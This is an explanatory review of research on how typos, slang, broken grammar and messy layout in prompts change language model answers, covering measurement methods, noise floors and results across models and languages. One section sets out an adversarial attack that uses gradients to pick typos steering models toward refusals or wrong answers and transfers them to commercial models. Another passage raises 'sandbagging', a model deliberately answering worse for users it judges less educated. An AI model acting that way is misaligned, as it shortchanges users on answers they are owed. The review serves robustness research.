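# How typos, casual wording and poor writing in a prompt affect a language model's answer

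## How can the way a question is written change the answer?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and the text a person types to one is called a prompt. Models sometimes answer a question worse when it is written with misspellings, broken grammar, slang or stray line breaks than when the same question is written in tidy sentences. How much worse depends on the model, the task and which of these features the prompt has, and researchers disagree about the cause.

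Untidy prompts are common. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a question-answering chatbot on WhatsApp, reports spelling errors in 9% of the questions that users typed and, in a separate count, found that 11% were bare lists of keywords. People also seem to write less carefully to a machine than to a person. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) used a language model to score messages sent to human agents and to a chatbot. The messages to humans scored 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness, but were no more informative. Prompts may also be getting less careful over time. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) annotated 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, and found the later ones more fragmentary, less polite and more likely to leave the requested action unstated.

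### From prompt to answer

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The split depends on spelling, capital letters and spaces, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can become three different tokens. A misspelling often breaks a familiar word into rarer fragments.

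The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The river that flows through Vienna is the", most of the probability should go to "Danube". The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on all the tokens in the text, which reflect how a question is worded as well as what it asks. A typo or a "lol" can therefore shift the probabilities even when a human reader would see no change in meaning.

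Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a huge body of books, news articles, code and web pages. The resulting base model continues text, so it may well follow one quiz question with another. Developers then use a second phase, called post-training, to turn it into a chat model, which follows instructions and answers users as an assistant. In this phase, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and then to favour the replies that people or other models prefer. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an influential view that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. If this view is right, the chat model could keep habits that the base model picked up from predicting text.

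### One question, five versions

| Version | Text | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Which river flows through Vienna? | nothing |
| Misspelt | Wich rivr flows thruogh Vienna? | spelling |
| Ungrammatical | Which river it is flow through the Vienna? | grammar |
| Slangy | yo what river goes thru vienna lol | register |
| Badly laid out | WHICH river / / flows through / Vienna ?? (each slash marks a line break) | layout |

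Register is how formal a piece of writing is, from slang to official prose. Layout covers spacing, capitals, punctuation and line breaks. All five versions are questions about the same fact, and a person who knows it would answer "the Danube" to each.

Real messages mix these cues. The slangy question above also lacks a capital letter and a question mark, and when Zhang and Yu had a model rewrite a polite travel request in a terse style, the result was "paris next month. flights hotels?", which drops both the courtesy and the grammar. Longer prompts can have problems beyond their individual sentences. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) use a rubric from the teaching of English as a second language that marks content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics separately, so a prompt can score poorly on organization even if every word is spelt correctly.

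To find out which cue makes an answer worse, researchers usually alter one thing at a time. Each deliberate change, called a perturbation, is meant to leave the prompt's meaning intact. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 perturbations, from typos and dropped words to doubled spaces and odd quotation marks. For misspellings, researchers also report a typo rate, the share of characters or words they altered. The rate depends heavily on which unit they count. The misspelt question above has a typo rate of 60% by words, since three of its five words contain errors, and about 14% by letters, since four of its 28 letters are missing or out of place.

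### Comparing clean and altered prompts

The standard way to measure the effect of writing quality is a paired comparison. Researchers take a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and make an altered copy of each question. They give both versions to the same model and score the answers in the same way. Comparing the answers that careful and careless writers receive would not isolate the effect of the writing, because the two groups ask different things. Pairing keeps the difficulty of the questions the same on both sides. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) uses four versions of each prompt: clean, rewritten in second-language English, with typos, and with both. This design can show whether the two faults together lower scores by more than the sum of their separate effects.

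The comparison works only if the altered question can still be answered. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a large test of prompt sensitivity, checked whether the altered question still held all the information needed to answer it, and it did in 99.8% of the cases judged. Tran used a stricter test, asking a model whether the original and altered texts mean the same. The model answered yes for every pair with a change of layout, but for only 74% of pairs with word-level edits such as typos and dropped words. Some of the harm that a study attributes to typos may therefore come from edits that made the question vaguer.

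A paired comparison can produce three measures. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher asks a chat model 200 questions and requests a short explanation with each answer.

| Run | Correct answers | Change in accuracy | Answers that differ from the first run | Of these, right turned wrong | Judged quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 160 (80%) | – | – | – | 4.2 |
| Clean, asked again | 161 (80.5%) | +0.5 points | 12 (6%) | 4 | 4.1 |
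| Misspelt | 152 (76%) | −4 points | 30 (15%) | 16 | 3.9 |
| Badly laid out | 160 (80%) | 0 | 28 (14%) | 11 | 4.1 |

The simplest measure is the change in accuracy. Here, misspelling lowers accuracy from 80% to 76%, a drop of 4 percentage points. Some papers would report this as a relative drop of 5%, since 4 is 5% of 80.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes between the original and altered versions. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, count every change. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. The misspelt row has a flip rate of 8% on the narrower definition and 15% on the wider one, so readers need to know which definition each study uses before comparing flip rates.

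When a task has no single correct answer, such as drafting an email, a person or, more often, a second language model scores the quality of each reply. Zhou and colleagues scored replies on a five-point scale and aspects of each prompt's fluency from 1 to 4. Replies scored between 0.04 and 0.14 points higher for each one-point rise in a given aspect of fluency. Their judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two human annotators' scores. That agreement is loose enough that a single score means little, but an average over thousands of replies can still show a small effect.

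A model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same, as the last row of the table illustrates. Messy layout changed 28 answers but not the total correct, because it spoiled 11 correct answers, repaired 11 wrong ones and replaced 6 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Real models do this too. When Tran exchanged words for others that people often confuse with them, net accuracy barely moved on any of the models, yet around fifty answers changed on each. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compared differently worded instructions for one medical-records task and found that wordings with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates. A high flip rate shows that the answers are unsteady, but only a fall in accuracy or quality shows that the untidy writer is worse off.

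### The noise floor

Some answers would have changed even if the wording hadn't. In the invented table, the model answered 12 questions differently when the researcher asked the clean version again. Chatbots normally draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so when two tokens are about equally likely, either may be chosen. Developers can make the software always take the most probable token by setting a control called temperature to zero, but answers from commercial services still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

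Some answers change even when the prompt is identical. A fair estimate of the effect of untidy writing starts by subtracting the share of answers that change this way, called the noise floor. In the table, this leaves about 9 percentage points of changed answers for misspelling and 8 for layout.

Current models sometimes change their answers even when a question is repeated word for word, at rates that range from trivial to large. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) put the same multiple-choice exam questions to three OpenAI models twice. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers, GPT-5.6 Terra 6.2% and GPT-6 Luna 16.8%. Shuffling the answer options, which ought not to matter, changed 1.6%, 6.7% and 21.0% respectively. Without the repeat run, a reader would have blamed the shuffling for nearly all the changes in Terra's answers, though most would have happened anyway.

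Subtracting the rate at which a model changes its answer when the same prompt is repeated can also change how models compare. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models reasoning problems in two equivalent forms. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, changed its answer on 42.7% of them and GPT-5 on 14.3%, so the small model looks about three times as sensitive to presentation. But Qwen3.5-9B also changed its answer on 35.2% of identical repeats, and GPT-5 on 6.3%. Subtracting these rates leaves similar gaps of 7.5 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 7.9 for GPT-5.

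Many studies don't rerun the same prompt to see how much the results vary by chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of how much a model's results vary with the prompt as an upper limit. A model's judgments of quality also vary by chance. In an extreme case in *JudgeSense* (2026), a model acting as judge contradicted itself on more than a fifth of identical prompts.

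Even if an edit changes more answers than the noise floor, that does not show that spelling, or any other particular cue, is what matters, because almost any edit changes some answers. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions flipped 14.9% of answers, but rewording a single sentence flipped 14.1%, so the first figure does not by itself show bias. They also found that the flip rate tends to rise as a rewording changes more of the tokens, so they recommend comparing any edit with a harmless rewording of the same size. For a typo study, that control would be a correctly spelt paraphrase that changes as many tokens as the typos do. A study that meets this demanding standard deserves more weight than one that reports only a raw drop in accuracy.

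### Two explanations

If a drop survives all these checks, one explanation is misreading: the altered text either hides the meaning or is unlike the text on which the model was trained. A misspelt word reaches the model as an unfamiliar run of tokens, and the model may recover the wrong word or none. Slang and odd layout can be legible but rare in the training data, a mismatch that researchers call distribution shift. Zhang and Yu worried, for example, that a company might train a model on conversations between customers and human agents, then use it on the blunter messages that people send to chatbots. On this explanation, the same damage to the text does the same harm, whoever seems to have written it.

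The other explanation is that the model infers something about the writer and answers to match. Text on the internet comes from people, so predicting it well requires predicting them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a web forum, where continuing a discussion requires the model to simulate the participants, including their goals and writing styles. A base model would then implicitly estimate who wrote the text so far, here called author inference, and a careless question would make a careless continuation more probable. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models do echo the style of the person they are talking to, base models more than instruction-tuned ones and small models more than large ones, although echoing a style doesn't necessarily make the answers wrong. A chat model would estimate traits of the person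 asking, such as how educated they are, which is called user inference. It might then use simpler words, which could help the reader, or give a worse answer than it is able to, which is called sandbagging here.

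## How much accuracy do spelling mistakes cost?

A random typo in about one word in ten usually lowers a language model's accuracy by a few percentage points. The loss is larger in mathematics, where a typo can change a number, and larger still when an algorithm searches for the most harmful typos. The few results for recent commercial models conflict.

### Random typos across tasks and languages

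*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison. Its program, MulTypo, imitates typing mistakes on the keyboards of twelve languages by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the same row, adding a letter, dropping one or swapping two. To keep the mistakes realistic, it swaps two letters only if a touch typist would hit them with different hands, picks long words more often than short ones, and never alters the first letter of a word. It also leaves numbers alone, so that a typo cannot change the sum in a maths question. The researchers showed people English sentences with MulTypo's errors and others with errors that ignored the keyboard layout. On average, people judged 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 of the others.

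Zhao and colleagues define the typo rate as the number of typos per 100 words. They tested rates of 10%, 40% and 70% on 18 open models, which anyone can download. The models were three sizes each of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, in both base and chat versions.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen chat models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as they did with clean text, but their reading-comprehension scores fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Their accuracy on school mathematics fell most as the typo rate rose, from about 40% on clean questions to about 27% at a 70% rate. A model can often judge how two sentences relate from their gist, but it needs every detail to solve a word problem, and a misreading in the first step makes the later steps wrong.

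The effect of typos also varied by language. At a 10% typo rate, averaged over the tasks, Gemma's score rose by 2% in English but fell by 12% in Russian. OLMo's fell by 3% in English and 16% in Russian, and Qwen's fell by 17.5% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope best in English, but Qwen's score fell by 5.6% in English, more than in German, French or Russian. Typos also harmed translation out of English less than translation into English, which fits the general pattern because the typos are in the other language when translating into English.

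The source of the errors can matter as much as their number. Zhao and colleagues gave a mid-sized Gemma chat model school maths problems with a 40% typo rate. The model scored 42.7% with MulTypo's errors, 36.2% with real edits from Wikipedia's revision history, and 26.0% with errors that ignored keyboard layout. They suggest that realistic typos do less harm because the training data already contain many like them. Some of the Wikipedia edits are not typos, because they replace a word with one that has a different meaning.

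Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, found similarly modest losses on English exam questions. They tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, a rough measure of a model's size). They added typos to the questions but not to the answer options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, each model lost between 0.8 and 2.8 points when 10% of a question's words contained typos. Typos in half the words lowered scores by about 6 points on average. Doubling a letter in half the words lowered scores by less than 3 points, presumably because each word keeps all its letters.

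Typos made no consistent difference on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models had little accuracy to lose, since all but one scored between 24% and 35% on the questions without typos, and guessing among the four options would give 25%.

### What the typo hits

In Japanese, some kinds of input error lower accuracy by several points, while others don't lower it. People usually type Japanese by spelling out the sounds in Latin letters, which software then converts into Japanese characters, so one wrong key can garble a whole word. For example, "sanka" becomes the word for participation, but "sanak" becomes a string of unrelated characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, applied five kinds of error to 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models. They altered 10% of the characters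 or words that each kind of error could affect, with at least one error per question.

| Input error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys swapped | 56.2% |
| One key replaced by another | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed with Japanese conversion switched on | 60.9% |
| Latin letters and digits in double-width form | 61.0% |

The last three types of error barely reduced accuracy, perhaps partly because there were fewer places to introduce them. The researchers could swap in a soundalike only for words on a prepared list, and the other two errors need Latin letters or digits in the question. But models also handled some obvious errors. In a question about games consoles, "original sin" replaced the word for "currently", which sounds the same in Japanese. The model still answered correctly because the rest of the question gave enough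 context.

English soundalikes did just as little harm in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 95 of 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It solved 93 when the researchers replaced 10% of the words with the kind of soundalikes that speech recognition produces, and 79 when they instead swapped two neighbouring letters in 10% of the words.

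Part of that fall comes from changed numbers. Unlike MulTypo, the program that Zhu and colleagues used can alter digits. If it turns 15 into 51, the model gets a different problem, and the grader marks a correct solution to that problem as wrong. Among questions that four smaller models had answered correctly without typos, they got 77% wrong when a swap hit a number and 33% wrong when it did not. Some of the reported loss in mathematics is therefore a fault in the test, though the 33% suggests that misspelled words also reduce accuracy.

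In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that typos lower accuracy much more when they are in text needed to solve the problem. They took maths problems that contain an irrelevant extra sentence and put typos either in that sentence or in an equally long passage needed for the solution. Typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 21 points for typos in the needed passage.

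These differences in design may partly explain why studies disagree about the same model. Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model from 2024, lost 1.8 points on MMLU when Kodavali and Singh put typos in 10% of the words. At the same rate, it lost 11 to 18 points on four other tests when Zhu and colleagues replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. Kodavali and Singh left the answer options free of typos, so the model could sometimes recognise the right option without fully understanding the question. The tests also differed, and nobody has run both designs on the same questions.

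### Larger, newer and reasoning models

Larger models get more answers right whether or not the text contains typos. Whether typos harm them less depends on whether the loss is measured as a share of the original score or in percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found that at a 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma chat model lost 9.9% of its typo-free score and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo shows the same trend, but Qwen does not. The smallest and largest Gemma models both lost between 2 and 2.5 percentage points, which was a smaller share of the largest model's score because it started much higher.

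Model size doesn't reliably predict the loss in other tests either. The largest model that Kodavali and Singh tested, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, lost 6.8 points on MMLU when half the words had typos, twice as much as a Gemma model half its size. The smaller Phi-3.5-mini lost 10.6 points, the most of any model they tested. Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models lost this much accuracy because Microsoft trained them largely on synthetic and carefully filtered text, which contains few typos. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the losses are an example of distribution shift.

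Turning a base model into a chat model does not reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues found that chat versions started from higher scores but often lost at least as many points as their base versions. In the *LANTERN* results, which include four pairs of base and chat models, typos in half the words made the chat version lose more on MMLU in two pairs and less in the other two.

There is little evidence on newer commercial models. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026 before its GPT-6 series, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. They ran it with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, which makes the model work through a problem at length before it answers.

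| GPT-5.4, average of four tests | Clean | Wrong neighbouring key in 10% of words | Swapped letters in 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Reasoning high | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

These are large losses for a strong model, and damaged numbers cannot account for all of them. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 lost 23 points on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Few of those scenes depend on a number. GPT-5.4 also held up no better than the older GPT-4o, which lost 8 points to wrong keys and 6 to swapped letters.

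Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos do more damage when the model reasons, because it carries an early misreading through more steps. The evidence for this is weak. When the typos were wrong keystrokes, they cost the model about 22 more correct answers out of 400 with reasoning than without, and 17 of those were on HellaSwag. On PIQA, a test of practical common sense, reasoning halved the loss, from 16 points to 8.

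Zhao and colleagues also tested three Qwen3 models in five languages on harder mathematics, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Accuracy generally fell as the typo rate rose. The 8-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy than the smaller ones, and the largest losses at high typo rates were in Bengali and Russian. The study shows that harder problems remain sensitive to typos, but its models are far smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots.

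### Typos chosen to do harm

All these tests placed typos at random. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, instead used an algorithm to search for typos that make the model more likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question". The aim is to push the model towards wrong answers in general, whether or not it refuses.

In symbols, the algorithm tries to minimise the loss

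L = −log p(T | Q),

where T is the unhelpful reply, Q is the question with its typos, and p(T | Q) is the probability that the model gives to T after reading Q. The loss falls as the unhelpful reply becomes more likely. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm calculates the gradient of the loss for each word, which measures how strongly a small change in that word would affect the loss. It keeps a shortlist of the most influential words.
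2. It makes a batch of copies of the question. In each copy it puts one typo into a word picked at random from the shortlist: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
3. It runs the model on every copy and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

Each round adds one typo to the previous round's copy of the question, so eight rounds leave eight typos. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, fell from 43.7% to 38.6% with one typo, 27.1% with four and 19.2% with eight.

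This is close to a worst case. The attacker needs access to the model's internal calculations and can discard every harmless typo, whereas a person in a hurry misspells words without knowing which ones the model depends on. Gan and colleagues also tested four random edits, and Mistral scored 39.2% on the same problems. Averaged over three benchmarks, four random edits lowered the accuracy of three models by 0.3 to 2.6 points, while four chosen edits lowered it by 6.3 to 11.9 points.

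The attack mostly changes words that carry meaning. Nearly half its edits were to nouns, and in maths problems it often changed words such as "many", "each" and "total". Its most common edit was an extra space, which readers easily miss.

The harmful typos also work on models other than the one the algorithm attacked. Gan and colleagues gave two OpenAI models questions they had damaged using Mistral, with 100 questions per benchmark. On GSM8K, eight edits lowered the accuracy of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, from 72% to 58%, and that of GPT-4 from 88% to 81%. GPT-4 lost only 2.3 to 3.5 points per benchmark, averaged over the different numbers of edits. An attacker could prepare typos on a small open model and use them against a commercial one, but even in 2024 most of them failed against the stronger model.

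An earlier and much-cited benchmark, *PromptRobust* (2023), reported larger effects. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, summarise its findings as drops of roughly 20% to 33% from small changes such as typos and grammatical errors. Those figures come from deliberate attacks on models from 2023 or before, so they are weak evidence of how much ordinary typing mistakes lower accuracy today. The effect also depends on the setting. When Gan and colleagues reran one of the benchmark's letter-level attacks, which puts errors in the instructions but not the question, their three models lost 0.1 points on average. Their prompts included several worked examples, which may have shown the models what to do despite the errors.

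### A case in which typos seemed to help

A fault in the grading can disguise the effect of typos, as it did in a programming experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, an online account of the experiment, describes adding typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, at rates of up to 16%. At the highest rate, accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, the larger model, and rose by 22% for Haiku, the smaller and cheaper one.

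The experimenters first guessed that hard-to-read text makes a model try harder, as some psychologists have claimed about people reading difficult fonts. But the answers, whose length they used as a rough measure of effort, got shorter as typos increased. Two generations of Haiku improved with typos, but none of the other small models they tried, from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families, did. Haiku's accuracy fell with typos on two other benchmarks, one of mixed reasoning puzzles and the other the hardest part of GPQA.

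In the saved outputs, Haiku and Opus often wrote several blocks of code for one task. The grading program read only the last block, so a correct solution in an earlier one got no credit. As the typo rate rose, Haiku switched from several blocks to one in about 20% of cases, so the grader found the right code more often. When the experimenters graded every block, Haiku's improvement disappeared.

The typos changed the format of Haiku's answers, which the grading program scored as a gain in skill. Changing only the grading program raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, an increase as large as the apparent gain from typos. The same fault could make a harmless typo look harmful, if the typo led a model to put its answer where the program didn't search for it.

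A similar fault probably explains an odd result in *LANTERN*. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question, the smallest Gemma base model scored 7.35% on clean questions and 22.17% with typos in a tenth of the words. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so the 7.35% suggests that the scoring missed many of the model's answers, though Kodavali and Singh read the result as a sign of robustness. The chat version's score rose similarly, from 9.38% to 28.90%.

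### How many typos do people make?

According to the account of the Claude experiment, the human typo rate is about 3%, and models are mostly robust within that range. The account cites no source for the figure and does not specify whether it counts letters or words. The sample sentences suggest that it counts letters, because three of the 24 words contain errors at a 4% rate and twelve do at 16%. If so, a person with a 3% typo rate misspells roughly one word in ten.

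| Study | What the typo rate counts | Rates tested | Loss at the level nearest to 3% of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Typos per 100 words | 10–70% | About 2–4 points, chat models, average of five tasks |
| Kodavali and Singh | Share of the question's words | 10–50% | 0.8–2.8 points on MMLU |
| Mibayashi and Ohshima | Share of the characters or words that the error can affect | 10% | 5–7 points for wrong or swapped keys |
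| Zhu and colleagues | Share of words | 5–30% | 11–17 points for small open models, 5–15 for GPT-5.4 |
| Gan and colleagues | Edits per question | 1–8 edits | 0.3–2.6 points for four random edits |

If the 3% counts letters, the lightest setting in most of these studies is close to ordinary typing, and few people would send text with the 30% to 70% typo rates tested. If it counts words, even a 10% rate is about three times the human figure. Either way, the results at high typo rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

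The stated typo rate can also be misleading. Lou and Shin put typos into 100 law exam questions, at rates from one every four words to one every two, and tested three small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy generally fell, though not always steadily, and the ranking of the models changed. But in their printed example of one typo every four words, six of the first 13 words contain errors.

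Most people also correct many of their mistakes before sending a message. In the WhatsApp study *WaLLM*, only 9% of typed questions contained a spelling error, whereas the laboratory tests try to put errors into every question. If spelling errors in a question lower the chance of a right answer by 3 points, and 9% of questions contain them, the average loss is about 0.3 points over all questions. The 15-point loss that Zhu and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 at its worst would average about 1.4 points. Someone who misspells words in every message would still see the full drop in accuracy.

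### Can correction recover the loss?

Zhu and colleagues had little success correcting the text before the model answered. They tried several methods on 100 questions each from GSM8K and BoolQ, a test in which the model reads a passage and answers yes or no. With a spell-checker, the model got about three more answers right on BoolQ when the errors were wrong keys, but about four fewer on GSM8K when they were swapped letters, partly because the spell-checker sometimes replaced a misspelled word with the wrong word. Changes this small could be chance. Warning the model that the text might contain errors lowered accuracy in all four conditions.

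Asking the small Llama model to rewrite the question first had a much clearer effect, lowering its accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13% because the rewriting changed the passage that held the answer. A larger Llama model did the rewriting more safely, recovering the whole loss from wrong keys on BoolQ but none of the loss in the other three conditions. Spell-checkers can't detect swapped digits, such as 15 typed as 51.

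Developers can also train a model on prompts that contain typos. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a new Arabic-focused model, describes training it on 5,131 examples that include misspelt, run-together and dialect-mixed questions, each paired with an answer to the question the user meant to ask. Native speakers wrote seed questions, another model produced variants and answers, and three more models checked that each answer addressed the intended question. A further 10,000 prompts contain misspellings that make the meaning ambiguous. The developers want the model to ask the user what they meant when it cannot tell.

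## Do ungrammatical and non-native English lower the quality of answers?

Clumsy grammar and simple phrasing usually reduce a language model's accuracy only slightly. In the one large test that used prompts by real people, advanced non-native speakers got answers about one percentage point less accurate than native speakers on tasks with a right answer. Rewriting questions to imitate beginners' English lowers accuracy by 15 points or more, but the rewriting also spoils some of the questions. In open-ended tasks such as drafting an email, vague or error-filled prompts get slightly lower-rated replies, and some of that difference may come from information missing from the prompts.

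### Errors in the instruction

In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) added errors to the instructions in translation prompts but left the language names and the text to be translated unchanged. They took four instructions that translation systems had used in a 2024 competition and applied seven kinds of error to them at varying strengths. Six models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four small open ones) each translated 500 passages in each of three language pairs. COMET, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation, scored the results.

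The researchers used a small language model to measure how close each damaged instruction remained to the original, so that they could compare different kinds of error on one scale. They then correlated that closeness with translation quality. A correlation near 1 means that quality falls steadily as the instruction becomes less similar to the original, while one near 0 means that quality doesn't change in any regular way.

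| Kind of error | What "Translate this from English to Chinese" can become | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter changes, as a control | Reaajaky fgo trormm English ttk Chinese | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | Tranzlate thees from English to Chinese | 0.75 |
| "Lazy user": misspellings and casual wording | – | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings and typos | Tranzlate dhiss from English to Chinese | 0.49 |
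| "Learner": misspellings and simplified phrasing | – | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | Chinese version of this pls | 0.44 |
| Simplified, learner-like phrasing | Make this text in Chinese from English | 0.18 |

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that spelling errors do the most harm and simplified phrasing the least. That order is plausible, but it is based on correlations, which measure how regular a decline is, not how steep. The phrasing errors were also tested at only two strengths, compared with ten for the common misspellings, so their correlation is based on fewer versions of each prompt. That correlation was 0.59 for one instruction and −0.67 for another, which worked better in learner's English than in its original form.

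Switching between the four clean instructions changed translation quality more than most realistic errors did, and the best instruction for one model could be the worst for another. Common misspellings in one of the shorter instructions, which had few words to misspell, had no consistent effect on quality.

The scores fell mainly because models followed the instructions less exactly. The researchers read a sample of the worst-scoring outputs and found that a model's translations changed little as the errors in the prompt increased. But the models added more text around the translation, such as an announcement, the source sentence or a paraphrase of the prompt, and this lowered the automatic scores. Schmidtová and colleagues point out in the first version of the paper, from 2025, that a person could still pick out the translation. Models also replied more often in the wrong language. GPT-4o-mini,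 by contrast, added little text, and its scores fell more often because its translations were worse.

When the researchers set the chance of changing each letter to 70% or more, the instructions became illegible. Models sometimes asked what the user meant, but they frequently produced a valid translation because they could infer the task from the language names and the source text. Few other requests are as easy to guess. In a maths problem or an exam question, the errors are in the text of the problem itself.

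### Errors in the question itself

*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* tests that harder case. The researchers rewrote benchmark questions in beginner's English, with separate versions for speakers of eight languages, including Arabic and Spanish. They added typos with MulTypo, the keyboard-based program from the multilingual typo study. One of the four models they tested was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and the scores for beginner's English are averages over the eight languages.

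| Model | Clean | Typos at a 70% rate | Beginner's English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 80.8% | 70.4% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 77.3% | 67.2% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 42.2% |

Beginner's English cost GPT-5.2 about 15 points, three times as much as the most extreme typos. To see whether the two faults make each other worse, the researchers calculated

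δ = (loss from beginner's English + loss from typos) − loss from both together.

A δ of zero means that the losses add up, and a positive δ means that they overlap. For Llama-3-8B, δ is about 13 points, so a second fault lowers accuracy less when the first is already present. For the other three models, δ is between 0 and 2 points. The paper reports an overlap of about 11 points for GPT-5.2, but the accuracies it prints don't support that figure.

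These losses look like strong evidence that grammar matters, but they conflict with the translation result and with older work on the same exam. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) describes training models on grammar-correction data in reverse, so that they insert mistakes instead of removing them. Those mistakes lowered MMLU scores less than the study's other kinds of noise did. The paper attributes this to models having already seen plenty of ungrammatical text in training.

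The difference probably lies in how heavily the newer study altered the questions. It used a rewriting tool that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, built in consultation with a specialist in second-language learning. The tool works in three steps:

1. A language model replaces difficult words with simpler ones, until at most 15% of the words are above the chosen level.
2. The model goes through a list of grammatical features one at a time. It removes constructions that learners at that level have not mastered and adds mistakes typical of speakers of a particular language. Lee and colleagues found these typical mistakes by running a grammar checker over three collections of learners' essays.
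3. After each change, a second model checks whether the meaning is the same. The tool discards any change that fails.

When people reviewed a sample of changes that the second model had accepted, they judged that about 16% had altered the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert". A reader can probably still understand that sentence, but the tool also removes "as" from a later comparison in the same problem, and the meaning of that one is harder to recover.

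The WinoGrande results suggest that the tool spoilt many questions. In this test, the model picks which of two options completes a sentence, so guessing gives 50%. All seven models that Lee and colleagues tested averaged below 50% on the learner versions, at both beginner and intermediate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6% at beginner level. Hard-to-read sentences should push scores towards 50%, so scores below that suggest that some rewrites reversed the right answer or left no clear one.

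Very different models also lost about the same amount of accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini each solved about 96% of the original problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They solved 70.2%, 70.2% and 70.8% of the beginner versions for Arabic speakers, and 86.1%, 86.1% and 86.3% of those for French speakers. If the models had struggled to read broken English, the better readers should have lost less. A simpler explanation is that about a quarter of the Arabic versions and about a tenth of the French ones no longer led to the expected answer. In the later study, all four models, from Llama-3-8B to GPT-5.2, again lost similar amounts on GSM8K, between 19 and 22 points.

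Another reason Lee and colleagues give for the gap between languages is that training data contain more French and Italian than Arabic and Turkish. That may contribute, but it does not explain why three models from different companies agree to within a point. The losses were far smaller when the researchers used the tool to imitate 18 native dialects, such as Irish and Australian English. o4-mini averaged 87.3% on the dialect versions of MMLU, compared with 89.3% on the original. Non-standard grammar therefore seems to be a minor problem as long as the sentence keeps its information.

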